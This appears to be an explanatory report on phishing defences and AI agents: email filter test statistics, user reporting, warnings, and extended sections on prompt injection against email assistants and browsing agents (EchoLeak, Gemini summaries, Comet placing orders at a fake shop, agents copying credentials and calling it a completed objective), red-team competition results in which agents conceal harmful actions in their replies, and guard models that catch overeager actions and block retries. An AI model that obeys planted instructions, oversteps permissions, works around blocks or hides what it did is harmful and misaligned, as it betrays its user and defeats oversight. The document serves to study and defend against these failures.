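Nine of the 11 products in that test earned an award. They missed between 0.01% and 0.48% of the emails that linked to phishing or malware sites. The open-source filter Rspamd missed 45%, and its premium version missed about 6%.

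Virus Bulletin sent all the products the same live mail for 16 days. Most of the spam came from Project Honey Pot, which sets up decoy email addresses and collects whatever arrives. Nobody has a legitimate reason to write to a decoy, so the testers know which messages are bad without waiting for a recipient to notice, which avoids the gap in a filter company's own records. But decoys attract attacks sent in bulk, and an email written for one clerk would never reach them. The companies behind half of the products also kept their results private, and those results were probably not the best ones.

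The test is less informative about false alarms. Apart from two newsletters, the nine winners blocked none of the 1,177 legitimate messages, but a filter that blocks one in 400 legitimate messages could get the same result by luck. At that rate, the hypothetical firm would lose about 250 harmless messages.

Virus Bulletin's *VB ESA* (2026) reports a parallel test of products that add protection to Microsoft 365. As a baseline, the testers recorded what got past Microsoft's basic filter without the more advanced Defender for Office 365. The filter let through 108 of 25,610 spam messages (0.4%), including 6 of the 234 that carried malware but none of the 3,704 that were phishing. Virus Bulletin warns against generalising from these figures, which depend on the settings and the mix of mail.

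The result of zero missed phishing messages also depends on how the testers counted. They ran the filter in several installations at once and treated a message as stopped if any of them quarantined it. This rule makes sense for comparing add-on products, but it leaves out seven phishing messages that reached the inbox in one installation.

Microsoft's own figures come from customers' real mail. Besides the 0.003% miss rate mentioned earlier, Redmond Magazine reported that Microsoft wrongly blocked 0.001% of clean email. In its quarterly comparisons, Microsoft counts serious threats missed per 1,000 users, and says that the next-best gateway has missed 2.5 times as many as Defender. This count can rank products, but readers can't work out a miss rate from it without knowing how many attacks each user received. Microsoft also credits Defender with 96% of malicious messages caught after delivery.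 This appears to be Defender's share of the messages that some product removed, which would leave out any that nobody found.

### The inbox and the junk folder

With ordinary spam, people notice misses more easily than false alarms. A recipient who sees an advertisement for pills in the inbox knows at once that the filter has failed. A false alarm, which is a legitimate message marked as spam, sits in the junk folder among hundreds of real junk messages. A clerk will look there for an invoice she expects, but not for an enquiry from a new customer, because she doesn't know it exists.

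In Virus Bulletin's test, Microsoft's basic filter wrongly sent five of 376 legitimate messages to the junk folder. Microsoft generally puts spam in the junk folder and malicious mail in quarantine. False alarms are even harder to notice in quarantine, because users can reach it only through a separate website, if at all. The recorded false-alarm rate is therefore probably too low, for the same reason that the recorded miss rate is.

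A phishing email that the filter misses reaches the inbox, but the recipient can read it without recognising it as phishing. An operator who adjusts the filter's threshold in response to complaints will therefore hear about lost invoices and obvious spam, but rarely about successful fraud. Complaints about lost invoices lead the operator to raise the threshold, and missed phishing gives them no reason to lower it until someone discovers a theft.

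The junk folder isn't entirely safe. In one of Virus Bulletin's installations, 176 phishing messages ended up there, where someone looking for lost mail could open them. Microsoft has complained about outside tests that count such messages as missed. Virus Bulletin counts them as stopped, which is reasonable for most purposes because the folder is itself a warning. But someone who has just found a genuine invoice in junk has a reason to ignore that warning next time.

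### Reports from users

A report of a phishing email can help the operator find earlier copies and also changes how the filter treats future mail. Microsoft says its system applies the new verdict to later messages with a similar pattern. It warns that its filters may stay inaccurate without regular reports.

Reporting rates stay low even after training. DomainTools quotes Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, in which about 21% of users with recent training reported phishing emails, against a base rate of 5%. Even the higher rate leaves most misses unreported, but the operator does not need a report from everyone. If k people receive the same attack and each independently has a chance r of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is

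1 − (1 − r)ᵏ.

For an attack that reaches ten people, this is about 91% at the trained rate and 40% at the base rate. If the clerk is the only recipient, it falls to 21% and 5% respectively.

The operator also has to decide which reports to believe. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a long-running study of employees' reports, more than 60% of employees who reported anything were right at least 80% of the time. Between 13% and 22% were always wrong, depending on whether reporting ordinary spam counted as correct, although most of them had reported only one email. In 13% of the reports of simulated phishing, employees also said they had opened the link or attachment when they had not.

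Sorting reported emails by hand is slow, and companies are giving that job to AI too. In November 2025, Microsoft introduced an AI system that grades submitted emails with less manual review. Many people are reluctant to report emails because they expect no useful response, so faster answers should encourage them. But if the grader makes the same mistake as the filter, it could dismiss a correct report and falsely reassure the person who noticed the attack.

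Email systems sometimes prevent people from reporting phishing messages by forwarding them to APWG, an industry group that collects such reports (APWG, 2026). APWG's count of phishing email campaigns fell from 81,710 in the third quarter of 2025 to 35,583 in the first quarter of 2026, then rose to 83,951 in the second quarter. During that rise, the number of phishing websites increased by only about 10%. The swings in the email count probably reflect changes in reporting as well as in attackers' behavior.

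### Whether people treat the inbox as already checked

Some trust in a filter is justified, because a good one leaves few attacks in the inbox. But people may trust it more than its accuracy warrants, or extend the same trust to messages where a mistake would do serious harm.

*Cyber Security Behaviour In Organisations* (2020), a research review, warns that employees may have false confidence in their company's ability to block malicious email. Studies of how people judge individual emails give some idea of how that confidence works. In *Falling for Phishing* (2021), 68% of participants sometimes felt an email was safe because its footer or body contained security information. One participant trusted an email more because a notice said Forcepoint had scanned it, despite not knowing what Forcepoint was. Participants in *Why People Still Fall for Phishing Emails* (2024) reacted similarly, and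 one reasoned that fake emails don't usually explain how to identify fakes.

An attacker can type such a notice into any email. These studies show that people accept a claim of scanning as evidence of safety, even from a scanner they have never heard of. They do not measure whether people read less carefully because a real filter checks their email. To test that, researchers could give two groups of employees the same emails, tell only one group that a filter had checked them, and compare what each group opened and reported.

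A filter can give people a more accurate impression by showing when it is uncertain. This requires two thresholds, so that the filter blocks messages that score above the upper one, delivers those below the lower one, and adds a warning to those in between. *Put Your Warning Where Your Link Is* (2019) used an online experiment with 701 people to test where the warning should go. Some saw a conventional banner on the email. Others saw a warning close to the suspicious link, in some versions only when they moved the pointer over it. The strictest version disabled the original link, so people had to click on the address shown inside the warning. People clicked on phishing links less often with the link-focused warnings than with banners, and the strictest version worked best.

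Such a warning can't help with a phishing email that the filter scores as safe, and may even make that email more convincing. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear, Collins and Rand found that when only some false news headlines carried warnings, people rated the false headlines without warnings as more accurate. If the same happens with email, better warnings would reduce total harm but make the phishing emails that get no warning harder to notice.

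Zheng and Becker (2023), in *Checking, nudging or scoring?*, tested tools that people could use on any email, including one the filter had not flagged. They watched 27 university staff work through simulated inboxes without telling them the study was about security. One tool, a "check" button, in its final version listed past messages from the same address. This would help the clerk with a supplier's address that is one letter off, because the list would be empty. Most participants who used the final version found it very useful, but most of those given earlier versions did not notice the button until the researcher pointed it out.

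The participants also liked an orange banner with a suspicion score, although they did not read all of its advice. Zheng and Becker designed the study to find usability problems and did not compare detection rates, so it does not show how many attacks either tool would stop. It does suggest that the clerk needs a reason to press the button, which a convincing email would not give her.

### When an assistant reads the mail

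All of these aids assume that a person opens the message. If an assistant summarises the inbox, the person may never open it, and the filter can lose a report that might have corrected it. Suppose the attack on ten people asks for a change of bank details, and nine of them leave their routine mail to assistants. Only one person opens the message, so at the trained rate, the chance of a report falls from 91% to 21%. The other nine could still report it if their assistants' summaries made them suspicious, but a summary often omits the sender's exact address and the odd phrasing that would have given the attack away.

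An assistant could also notice signs of fraud that a hurried reader would miss, because it can read every message in full and compare a new account number with old invoices. A firm could have it report whatever looks wrong. Those reports would be useful, but they would omit the attacks that deceived the assistant.

In June 2025, Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, published a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that it named EchoLeak. Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching the mail, files and chats the employee can open. Aim Labs showed that an outsider could email the employee instructions meant for Copilot, an attack called indirect prompt injection. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could pass internal information from emails, stored documents and Teams messages to the attacker. The employee did not have to click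 on a link or even open the email.

An employee who did open the email might have thought it strange, but nothing on the screen would have connected it with the leak, which could happen days later while Copilot was answering a different question. No file would have gone missing either, so the employee would have had almost no chance of noticing. Only someone examining technical logs could have found the leak. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected. As far as anyone has shown, EchoLeak was demonstrated but never used to steal data.

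The following month, Marco Figueroa of 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI systems, described an attack on Google's Gemini that gave the user more to notice. A sender could hide text in an email that Gemini would still read. If the recipient asked for a summary, Gemini could add a false security warning with a phone number to call. The flaw did not itself expose any data, but the recipient might call the number and give the attacker a password. Google said it had seen no evidence of attackers using the method.

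A careful user could have noticed this failure, because the warning appeared in the summary but not in the visible email. To do so, however, the user had to doubt the summary and read the original email, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary. The user also had reason to believe the warning, since it seemed to come from Google rather than from the stranger who wrote it.

If the clerk read the original email herself, she could spot a fraudulent request for money, but she could not see text that an attacker had hidden from her. Her best protection against instructions aimed at the assistant is a system that does not let a stranger's email direct the assistant.

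### Labels that lend trust

The false Gemini warning worked because people trust Google. Websites have sought trust in a similar way for decades by displaying seals from organisations that certify them. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), the economist Benjamin Edelman compared sites carrying TRUSTe's privacy seal with other sites, using independent checks for problems such as spyware and unwanted email. About 5.4% of the sites with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without it.

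Edelman attributed the result to adverse selection, a term from insurance economics for the way the people most eager to buy a policy are often the most likely to make a claim. A dubious site gains much more from a seal than a well-known shop that customers already trust. Suppose that 250 of 10,000 sites are dishonest, and that 10% of honest sites and 40% of dishonest ones apply for a seal. If the certifier accepts every honest applicant and rejects half of the dishonest ones, 975 honest sites and 50 dishonest ones get the seal. Dishonest sites then make up 4.9% of those with the seal and 2.2% of those without it, even though the certifier screened applicants.

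In general, a label is good evidence only if honest sites are more likely than dishonest ones to end up with it. In this example, the certifier would have to reject more than three-quarters of the dishonest applicants. TRUSTe was paid by the sites it certified, so it had little incentive to be that strict. In 2014 it settled US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had skipped promised annual reviews of certified sites in more than 1,000 cases.

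Edelman found that sites with a seal from another certifier, BBBOnLine, were slightly more trustworthy than average, so his result does not apply to every seal. His data also come from the web of about 2006. Mail delivered to the inbox is clearly more trustworthy than average, because a decent filter delivers nearly all honest mail and only a small share of attacks.

Checks on an email's origin are weaker evidence than they appear. Răileanu and Luca describe a phishing email that impersonated the registry for Danish web addresses. The attacker sent it through the notification system of Jira, a business tool made by Atlassian, so it carried Atlassian's valid digital signature. The signature correctly showed that Atlassian's system had sent the email, but not who had written the text.

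The browser padlock had the same limitation. It meant that the connection was encrypted and that the site controlled the domain in the address bar, so a phishing site at a misspelled address could display it too. Once certificates became free and easy to get, honest and dishonest sites were almost equally likely to have a padlock, and it no longer helped people tell them apart. In a 2021 study by Google, only 11% of participants understood what the icon meant. In 2023, Google replaced the padlock in Chrome's address bar with a neutral settings icon, but Chrome still warns people when a connection is not secure.

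## Browsing agents that see and act in the user's place

A browser warning helps only if someone is looking at the browser, and a person using a browsing agent, an AI system that reads web pages and clicks, types or buys on a user's behalf, may look only at the agent's reply. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) describes the usual design, found in products such as Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, as an ordinary browser with an assistant in a side panel. The user types a task into the panel, and the assistant plans steps such as opening pages, pressing buttons and filling in forms. It uses a running history of what it has seen and done as context for its next step.

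A browsing agent often works in the user's own browser, where she is already signed in to her email and bank. It also reads far more material from strangers than an email assistant does. Anthropic, which makes the browsing agent Claude for Chrome, points out that every web page, embedded document, advertisement and script could carry an attacker's instructions.

### What the user no longer sees

Suppose the clerk asks a browsing agent to order a printer cartridge. The agent searches the web and follows an advertisement to a shop that imitates a well-known retailer to collect card numbers. The agent has fallen for a kind of fraud that also fools people, without anyone hijacking it.

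If the clerk had been shopping herself, the shop's web address might have made her suspicious. The agent also has the address and could check it more thoroughly than she would, for instance by looking up when it was registered. But she only told it to buy a cartridge, and if it skips the check, she has no way of knowing.

Her browser might also have blocked the shop. Most browsers compare each address with a list of known malicious sites and cover a listed page with a warning. LayerX, a company that sells browser security, compared three AI browsers with Chrome and Microsoft Edge and found that Comet and a smaller product, Genspark, blocked less than 10% of the malicious pages. Edge did best, blocking 54%, according to NHIMG's summary of the research, *AI browsers expose a new phishing control gap for enterprises*. LayerX also reported that Atlas blocked only 5.8% of real malicious pages.

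LayerX attributes the poor results of Comet and Genspark to missing protections. Guardio, another security company, found that Google's list of dangerous sites was active in Comet but did not include the fraudulent pages Guardio was using. The two companies may have tested different versions. A list can't block a fraudulent shop that is too new to be on it, so the shopper's own impression of the page still matters.

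Guardio's *Scamlexity* describes a 2025 test in which the company used an AI website builder to make a fake Walmart shop, opened it in the AI browser Comet, and told the agent to buy an Apple Watch. In some runs Comet refused because something seemed wrong, and in others it stopped and asked the user to finish the checkout. But sometimes it put the watch in the basket, filled in the saved address and card details, and placed the order without asking, even though the page contained plenty of clues that it didn't belong to Walmart.

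Typing in a card number is the last point at which a shopper might hesitate, and here the agent did it for her. Products differ in whether they ask the user to approve such a step. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive operations, while Comet carries on by itself once the user has started it. The survey found no documented testing of Comet by outsiders.

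Guardio does not report how many runs ended in a purchase, so its test gives no failure rate. It also sent no people to the fake shop for comparison. Guardio says the checkout would pass a casual glance, and some human shoppers would probably have paid too. The test still shows that the agent's behavior varied between runs. A user who has seen her agent refuse one fake shop has some reason to trust it with the next, but the same agent might have paid at the first shop on another try.

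In a second test, Guardio sent an email from a new ProtonMail address, posing as an investment manager at Wells Fargo. The email linked to a real phishing page that had been online for several days. Comet listed the message as a task from the bank, opened the link and prompted the user to enter her login details. The user could still read the page's address, but she had not seen the sender's address, which was a warning sign, and her own assistant had given her a reason to trust the page by presenting the request as genuine.

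### The final answer as evidence

When the agent finishes, the clerk reads that it has ordered the cartridge for $38 and that delivery is due on Thursday. Most of what she knows about the purchase comes from that reply, which was produced by the same system that made the mistake. If the agent mistook the shop for the real retailer, its reply will name that retailer. If an attacker's instructions have taken control of the agent, they may also shape the reply.

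Independent evidence comes only later, such as when she checks her card statement or the cartridge fails to arrive. Neither would reveal that the agent had also sent her address book to a stranger.

The clerk could compare the reply with the agent's log, but if an ordinary task takes 40 steps and she delegates ten tasks a day, she has 400 entries to read, and she delegated the tasks to save time. A harmful entry may also look like the ones around it. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the public competition described earlier, the organisers chose harmful actions that were part of the agent's normal work. In the scenario with the deadline email, someone reading the log would see nothing wrong with marking the message as read unless they knew that it mattered. A reassuring reply also gives the clerk no reason to open the log.

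The security consultancy Trail of Bits is sceptical for similar reasons about showing users everything an agent reads. Its paper *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* suggests displaying the exact text that goes to the model, which would expose passages hidden from human readers. But the consultancy expects people to accept long documents without reading them, and thinks the measure works better for short ones. Browser history also becomes less reliable because some agents add the pages they visit to it, so neither the user nor an investigator can assume that the user opened every page listed.

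A running commentary on the agent's work can help attackers as well as users. Digital Watch's *AI browsers expose new cybersecurity attack surfaces* describes experiments in which researchers led the AI browser Comet into phishing scams within minutes. Comet explained what it was seeing and doing, which gave the researchers information they could use to improve their phishing pages.

A log is much more useful to someone who already suspects a particular action. If the bank calls about a strange payment, the clerk can look in the log for the action that made it. The log can help her limit the damage, but only after something else has alerted her.

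### What the Arena measured

In the Arena, the final reply counted as part of the attack. Dziemian and colleagues published the results in March 2026. They counted 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model.

In most scenarios, two automated judges checked each attack for both harm and concealment. A program checked the agent's actions, and a language model scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria. One criterion was always whether the reply concealed both the planted instructions and the harmful action, and some scenarios also required the reply to mislead the user about what the agent had done. An attack passed only if every score was above 7, a threshold the organisers chose from experience with earlier competitions and did not tune on this one.

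Eight of the scenarios resembled browsing. The agent saw screenshots of simple web pages, such as a booking system, and operated them with a mouse and keyboard. Attackers controlled a sidebar, an advertisement or some other part of the page that an outsider could plausibly influence. In these scenarios, 3.1% of attack attempts succeeded, compared with 4.8% where agents used tools such as email or shopping functions, and 2.5% where they wrote code. Rates varied widely between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 16.2% of the browsing-like attempts, nearly twice its rate with tools. Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model overall, also failed more often here (1.1%) than with tools (0.6%).

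A low success rate per attempt gives limited protection against an attacker who can keep trying. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5. Only one in 200 succeeded, but those successes covered 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Someone who finds an attack that general can use it against many people who don't know one another.

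The success rate depends on the denominator, as it does for email filters. Participants could try an attack and see the result before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They submitted 67,634 attempts, about a quarter of the total. The overall success rate is 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Participants were competing for $40,000 in prizes and had a strong incentive to submit any attack that seemed to work, so the 3.2% figure probably misses few successes. But its denominator includes many trial-and-error attempts.

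Several features of the competition made attacks easier than they would be in practice. Participants saw the conversation in advance and knew which action they had to cause. The organisers switched off the filters that some companies place around their models, and they ran most of the models without the extended reasoning that may help them resist attacks. When they replayed successful attacks, 30% worked against one model, Kimi K2, with reasoning on and 35% with it off.

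Another restriction had the opposite effect. The attacker had one chance to plant instructions and the agent had one turn to respond, so the attacker could not adapt to the agent's behaviour over a long session. The organisers also judged each attack only once, and successful attacks did not always work again on the same model. The rates are best used to compare models under the same conditions, and are poor estimates of how often agents are hijacked in daily use.

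### Newer models

Developers have since replaced the models in the competition. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, announced plans for quarterly updates with new scenarios and models. Gray Swan, which ran the competition, sells tools for testing and monitoring agents, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. Anthropic now reports results on Gray Swan's benchmark when it releases a model. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced the July 2026 figures, which give the chance that an attacker succeeds in one attempt and within 15. The last column of the table shows what the 15-attempt figure would be if every attempt had the same independent chance of success.

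| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts | Within 15, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

All three models did better over 15 attempts than they would have if the attempts were independent. This would happen if the successes were concentrated in certain scenarios and repeated attempts at the others achieved little. If so, the average rate is too pessimistic for some tasks and too optimistic for others, and a user can't easily tell which kind she has delegated.

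Resistance to attack still varies widely between companies. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts in 16.5% of cases against Meta's Muse Spark, the most resistant model from outside Anthropic, and in 43.9% of cases against the least resistant version of GPT 5.6. Anthropic published these results comparing its own products with its competitors', although another company built the benchmark.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of 129 scenarios in Anthropic's own test. This is a strong result, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of the situations an attacker might create, it would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%. Attackers also don't choose situations at random. After some 6,000 attempts to hijack an AI assistant failed in a public challenge, the programmer Simon Willison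 (2026) wrote that he still would not use such a system where an injection could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might get through.

The published percentages do not separate how often an agent did something harmful from how often its reply hid the harm, a distinction that Dziemian and colleagues made. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models calls Claude Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. It also ranks the model among the best Anthropic has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The side-task tests measure what the model can do when researchers ask it to hide something. They do not establish that a hijacked Mythos 5.1 would conceal more from its user, but they are a reason to measure such concealment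 separately.

### Tests of real products

The software around a browsing agent's model determines which pages the agent can read and what it can do with them, and researchers have found weaknesses in that software as well.

Since 1995, browsers have enforced the same-origin policy, which prevents one website from reading or changing another's content. It allows a person to open a dubious site in one tab while her bank is open in the next. But an agent that can read both pages may carry information from one to the other. In early 2026, Franziska Roesner and David Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington tested seven browsers with agents for this risk and reported the results in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*. In ChatGPT Atlas, a malicious page obtained content from another site embedded in it after the user asked only for a summary. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and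 Comet gave their agents enough access for the same attack to work if a prompt injection succeeded.

In those four products, the same-origin policy, which used to hold regardless of a page's content, now depends on the model's judgment in resisting injection. Some agents could read passwords shown on screen as dots. The agents in Brave, Edge and Firefox had stronger protection because they could do less. According to the University of Washington, Firefox AI Mode was the least risky product and also the most limited.

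The attack on Atlas works only if the sensitive site allows other pages to embed it and has fairly permissive cookie settings. Roesner and Kohlbrenner call their demonstration a full proof of concept, but OpenAI declined their report, saying it lacked a complete prompt injection attack. Gifts from Microsoft, which makes Edge, partly funded the research.

The study also found that some agents mixed information from different websites in their long-term memory. An agent might reject a suspicious instruction at first, then act on it weeks later after losing track of its source. A user who noticed the later action would be unlikely to connect it with the original page.

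Trail of Bits found similar isolation failures in several products. In one demonstration, the user asked for a summary of a page and the agent silently signed her in to an account the attacker controlled. She might then have entered private information, believing the account was hers. Looking at the page would hardly have helped, since the website was genuine and its address was correct. Trail of Bits does not name the products because their makers declined to coordinate the disclosure, so outsiders can't check whether the makers have fixed the failures.

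Other tests come from companies with a more direct commercial interest. Brave doesn't sell an agent like Comet, but it makes a competing browser with its own assistant, and it has repeatedly published warnings about Comet and other AI browsers. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (Willison, 2025) quotes Brave's warning that a signed-in user could lose money or private data by having the browser summarise a single Reddit post. The attacker's instructions can be invisible to people in the screenshots that the agent reads, so even a user who watched every page the agent visited could miss them.

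LayerX tested six products: Atlas, Comet, Anthropic's Claude extension, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma. Its researchers built a page that tricked each agent into treating its task as a game in which one move was to copy the user's login credentials. All six agents copied the file they were sent to, which was a harmless stand-in for real credentials. The Next Web's *“BioShocking” tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords* reports that none of the agents flagged the theft, and that they described it afterwards as a completed objective.

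OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas, which suggests that LayerX had found a real flaw. According to LayerX's account in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, Perplexity closed the report without acting, the three smaller companies did not reply, and Anthropic attempted a fix that failed. LayerX contacted the companies between October 2025 and January 2026, months before Anthropic reported its perfect score with Opus 5. The two results concern different attacks and probably different models, so both may be correct.

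LayerX, Guardio and Brave each offer a product that a worried reader might choose instead of the ones they tested, and each chose which attacks to publicise. Their tests are good evidence that a failure was possible in a particular product at a particular time. They do not show how often ordinary users encounter such attacks, and none measured whether a person would have noticed.

### Whether people notice a deceptive agent

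Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, studied that question with 303 people recruited online. Each person used AI agents for three of nine everyday or professional tasks, such as answering email, choosing a job candidate or planning a trip. The researchers had compromised every agent. For example, the email agent leaked private information in a reply and then deleted the evidence, and the trip-planning agent raised the price of one option so that the user would pick another. Participants worked with realistic materials, including a functioning inbox, and did not know that the study was about security.

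Each of the three groups saw a different warning. The first got a single disclaimer at the start, the second got a small reminder beside each of the agent's responses, and the third got an alert that interrupted them when the agent produced something suspicious. After the tasks, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable, and counted "unsure" as noticing.

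In the disclaimer group, 8.6% of participants noticed something, compared with 20% of those who saw the constant reminder and 25% of those who got the interrupting alert. Fewer correctly identified the attack: 2.7% with the disclaimer and apparently 17.2% with the alert. Beforehand, about three-quarters of all participants had said they often checked the output of AI systems.

These percentages seem to count tasks rather than people, because elsewhere Li and colleagues divide the participants into 85 who perceived an attack and 218 who did not. That would mean 28% of people noticed an attack in at least one of their three tasks. The group sizes are inconsistent between the description of the method (101, 103 and 99 people) and the results (183, 60 and 60), and only the second set matches the reported overall rate of 14.1%. If the groups were that unequal, the random assignment did not work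 as described, and the comparison between warnings is less reliable. Even if the assignment was random, the difference between 20% and 25% is too small to mean much with 60 people in each group.

Asking participants whether anything seemed odd probably raised the noticing rates, since nobody normally asks users this after they work with an agent. Every task also contained an attack, so we can't know how many people would have reported something unusual in a task without one. On the other hand, participants had no money or job at stake, and some might look harder at their own bank account. Even if the true noticing rate were several times higher, most of these attacks would go unnoticed. If a firm's agents met 10,000 injections in a year and 0.2% succeeded, staff with a noticing rate of 8.6% would notice about two of the 20 successful attacks.

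The interrupting alert helped most where people could easily check the agent's work. In the task of finding information on the web, the share who noticed rose from 9.8% with the disclaimer to 50% with the alert. In the cover letter task, it rose from 6.3% to 40%. In the email and travel tasks, it rose to only 15%, from 9.3% and 7.9% respectively. Checking the agent's work on the travel task means finding the real prices, which is harder than rereading a cover letter. The tasks people most want to delegate are often the slowest to check, so an alert may help least with them.

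Knowing that a task was risky did not help much either. Participants rated the medical task the most serious, at 4.33 out of 5, yet noticed only 7.3% of the attacks in it. In the disclaimer group, people with advanced technical skills noticed 6.8% of attacks and others noticed 9.6%. Li and colleagues argue from this that experts are more vulnerable, but the gap could easily be chance. In the coding experiment described earlier, more skilled programmers found more of the hidden defects, but they could expose a defect by testing the code. Technical skill is less obviously useful for noticing that an agent has read a poisoned document.

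People who missed an attack often trusted the agents more after the experiment, particularly if they had seen the reminders or alerts. Some took the warnings as a sign that the system was looking after them, and one said an alert "improved my overall sense of safety". The warnings were meant to make people careful, but they gave some a false sense of safety, as scanning notices in emails do.

The researchers knew when to show the alert because they had planted the attacks themselves. In real use, a browsing agent would need other software, such as a guard model, to recognise a suspicious page or action first. If that software missed the attack, no alert would appear, and the user would be in much the same position as the people who had seen only a disclaimer.

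## Guard models that approve actions in place of people

A guard model can decide for the user instead of alerting her. Companies have taken this furthest with coding agents, AI systems that write software by editing files and running commands on a programmer's computer. One wrong command can delete a database or publish a password, so Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a guard model answers most of these requests, and in August it began making auto mode the default. OpenAI has built a similar system, Auto-review, for its agent Codex.

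### Approval fatigue

Anthropic made the change mainly because of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as they answer more permission prompts. Users approved 93% of the prompts they saw, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August the figure had risen to 97%, the company reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If 99 in 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of them, and OpenAI's guard model approves about that share. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, which is more telling. They are willing to disagree when they look at a proposal carefully, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

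Many users also avoid the prompts. About a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and about half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff allowed Codex to run any command beginning with "python", and such a command can do almost anything. For these people, a guard model replaces very little human review.

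### How auto mode decides

Auto mode first sorts actions by type. The agent can read and search files without approval because neither changes anything. It can also edit files inside the project folder, because the programmer can review those edits later in version control, the system that records changes to the code. Users can write rules that allow other commands, but auto mode suspends very broad rules, such as the one for "python". Everything else goes to the guard model, including most commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

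The guard model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the guard to a bad decision. It also removes the results of earlier actions, such as the text of web pages, so that instructions planted there never reach the guard. A separate program scans those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like an attack.

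With so much removed, the guard can lack facts it needs. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, for example, the guard can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. But when Anthropic tried showing the guard everything, it became worse at catching actions that went too far. When shown only the agent's actions, the guard missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things that users had clearly asked for.

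The guard decides in two stages. In the first, it gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. Most actions pass this stage and go ahead at once. If it answers "block", the guard reviews the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and may change its answer.

When the guard blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach instead of working around the block. The user can carry on with other work. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops if no user is present.

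### The first published figures

The second stage can only overturn blocks, so it can reduce false alarms but can only add to the misses. Anthropic measured both effects before launch.

| Test | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, in 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions allowed, in 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions allowed, in 1,000 synthetic data thefts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

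An agent takes an overeager action when it goes beyond what the user allowed while trying to do the user's task, for instance by using a password it happened to find.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of which are dangerous. With the first stage alone, the guard would block about 850 harmless actions and miss fewer than one dangerous action on average. With both stages, it would block about 40 harmless actions and miss between one and two dangerous ones. Adding the second stage avoids about 800 false alarms but misses roughly one more dangerous action. That may be worthwhile if users would otherwise switch the guard off, but not if the extra action deletes a company's records.

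The 17% is uncertain because it represents about nine actions out of 52. Even if those 52 were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. But Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out any actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the guard correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. A user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) without intending the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the guard's instructions but found no version that fixed the problem without doing more harm than good.

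The agent can also try again after a block. If each of three attempts at a dangerous action had an independent 17% chance of getting past the guard, at least one would succeed 43% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic tells the agent not to try to work around a block, but the example shows why the limit on consecutive blocks matters.

Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched off permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviewed every action.

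### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can edit the project's files but can't, for instance, use the internet freely. Auto-review judges only the actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, it would have stopped 720 times. OpenAI estimates that Auto-review generally reduces such stops about 200-fold.

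Auto-review approved 99.1% of escalated requests in a sample of OpenAI's internal traffic, so it rarely interrupts work. That figure doesn't measure how many of the approved requests it should have denied, so OpenAI tested that separately with synthetic cases. Auto-review correctly denied 90.3% of overeager actions. It also denied 99.3% of actions in which prompt injection led to running external code, stealing secrets or uploading data. When the test also included deletion and tampering, the rate fell to 90.2%, although the researchers often agreed that the missed cases were not serious.

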